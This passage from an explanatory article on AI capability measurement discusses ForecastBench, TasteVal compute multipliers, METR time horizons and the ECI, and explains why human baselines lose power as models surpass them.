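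*The copier line* also questions what parity means. Of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, 442 did worse than they would have by copying the market price they were shown, and none demonstrably beat it. Two forecasters who stay close to the market will have similar scores even if one knows much more, so the contest may be a poor measure of differences in skill on questions where a market price is shown.

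### Research experiments, with older models as references

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well models design experiments and draw conclusions from them. It uses eight AI research tasks that a program can score, including selecting training data and making models resist adversarial prompts. The model being tested describes each experiment, and a fixed coding agent carries it out, so the model's own coding ability matters less. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one H100 GPU.

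The researchers recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, and took the best attempt on each task as the baseline. If the expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a certain score and the model needs 20, the model has a compute multiplier of 2. Time odds in chess also express a lead as a ratio of resources. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts. Since the baseline was the best of several attempts, the lead over a typical expert was probably larger.

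The human baseline no longer helps rank models once they pass it. Suppose two models both match the expert's final score after 10 hours. One then stops improving, while the other keeps improving for another 30 hours. Both still have a multiplier of 4, because progress beyond the expert's score doesn't count.

Jaffe and Sherburn therefore use GPT-4 and Claude Opus 5.0 as additional references and compare each model with whichever reference is closest in release date. If a new model needs a third of the computing that Opus 5.0 needs, and Opus 5.0 needs half as much as the expert, the new model gets a multiplier of 6. Multiplying ratios like this is the same as adding rating gaps, and it carries the same risk that a direct comparison would give a different number. TasteVal can continue this way after models outscore every expert, if the tasks leave room for better results. The researchers chose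 tasks whose best possible scores are far beyond what the experts achieved. But the unit will mean less as the chain of comparisons gets longer, because only the first comparison involves people.

The choice of scale also changes the apparent speed of progress. The best models' compute multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. Measured by their final scores relative to the expert's, the same runs show no significant acceleration, with a doubling time of 14.6 months throughout. This is probably because scores rise slowly late in an attempt, so a slightly better model can reach the expert's final score many hours sooner.

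A five-point ECI lead can also be expressed as a compute multiplier in TasteVal. Since December 2025, the multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 ECI points, so a five-point lead corresponds to slightly more than a twofold advantage. Before then, it doubled every 15.7 points, and the same lead corresponded to only about a 1.25-fold advantage.

These tasks were deliberately easy to score, unlike much real research. When the researchers withheld the scoring method from Opus 5.0 on four of them, its multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks this could be chance. TasteVal also gives each model its research problem, so it does not measure how well models choose problems worth solving.

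### Time horizons, where people set the difficulty

In forecasting and TasteVal, people are competitors. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, instead uses them to measure how hard a task is. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the organisation pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve to each model's results. If t is the time a task takes a person, the model's chance of success is

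P = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

Here h is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it should succeed half the time, and b is how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and b is 1, the model should complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. The formula is the same as the ECI's, except that the logarithm of the time humans take replaces the estimated difficulty.

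GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model can work on its own. Models usually finish a task several times faster than people do. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average, and the chance of success varies widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third.

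In early 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave time horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task set.

The interval is so wide because the best models complete nearly all the tasks, leaving too few failures on long tasks to estimate where the success rate drops to 50%. Similarly, a perfect match score gives no finite rating gap. Other scales can't reliably fill in the missing values. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. If that still held at a score of 174, Fable 5.2 would have a horizon of about 64 hours, four times the longest that METR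 considered reliable on those tasks.

The tasks also provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks, and a model that can do one task in a family can often do the others. The estimates also depend on which tasks are used. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, but most of the new values were within the old intervals.

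Longer tasks would help, but they are harder to time. Few experts will spend weeks on a test, some of them fail, and METR already relies on estimates for some tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that multiplies all the human times equally shifts every model's horizon by the same factor. But the doubling time could also be wrong if METR used stronger people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

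Multiplying the human time a task takes by the same factor does not always add the same difficulty for models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly increases between two and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a three-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

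METR updated its evaluations in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warned that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, with estimated completion times, and tasks that depend on judgement. In one judgement task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Such tasks can show where models are still behind, but human verdicts will no longer be a reliable measure if models overtake the people judging them.

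A time horizon can still be measured when models are faster and more successful than everyone who tries the tasks, as long as some people can finish them. Once nobody can finish them, there is no human completion time to measure, and any estimate of it would be a guess. METR could then work out the difficulty of its tasks from the models' results, as Epoch AI does, but the scale would no longer be in hours.
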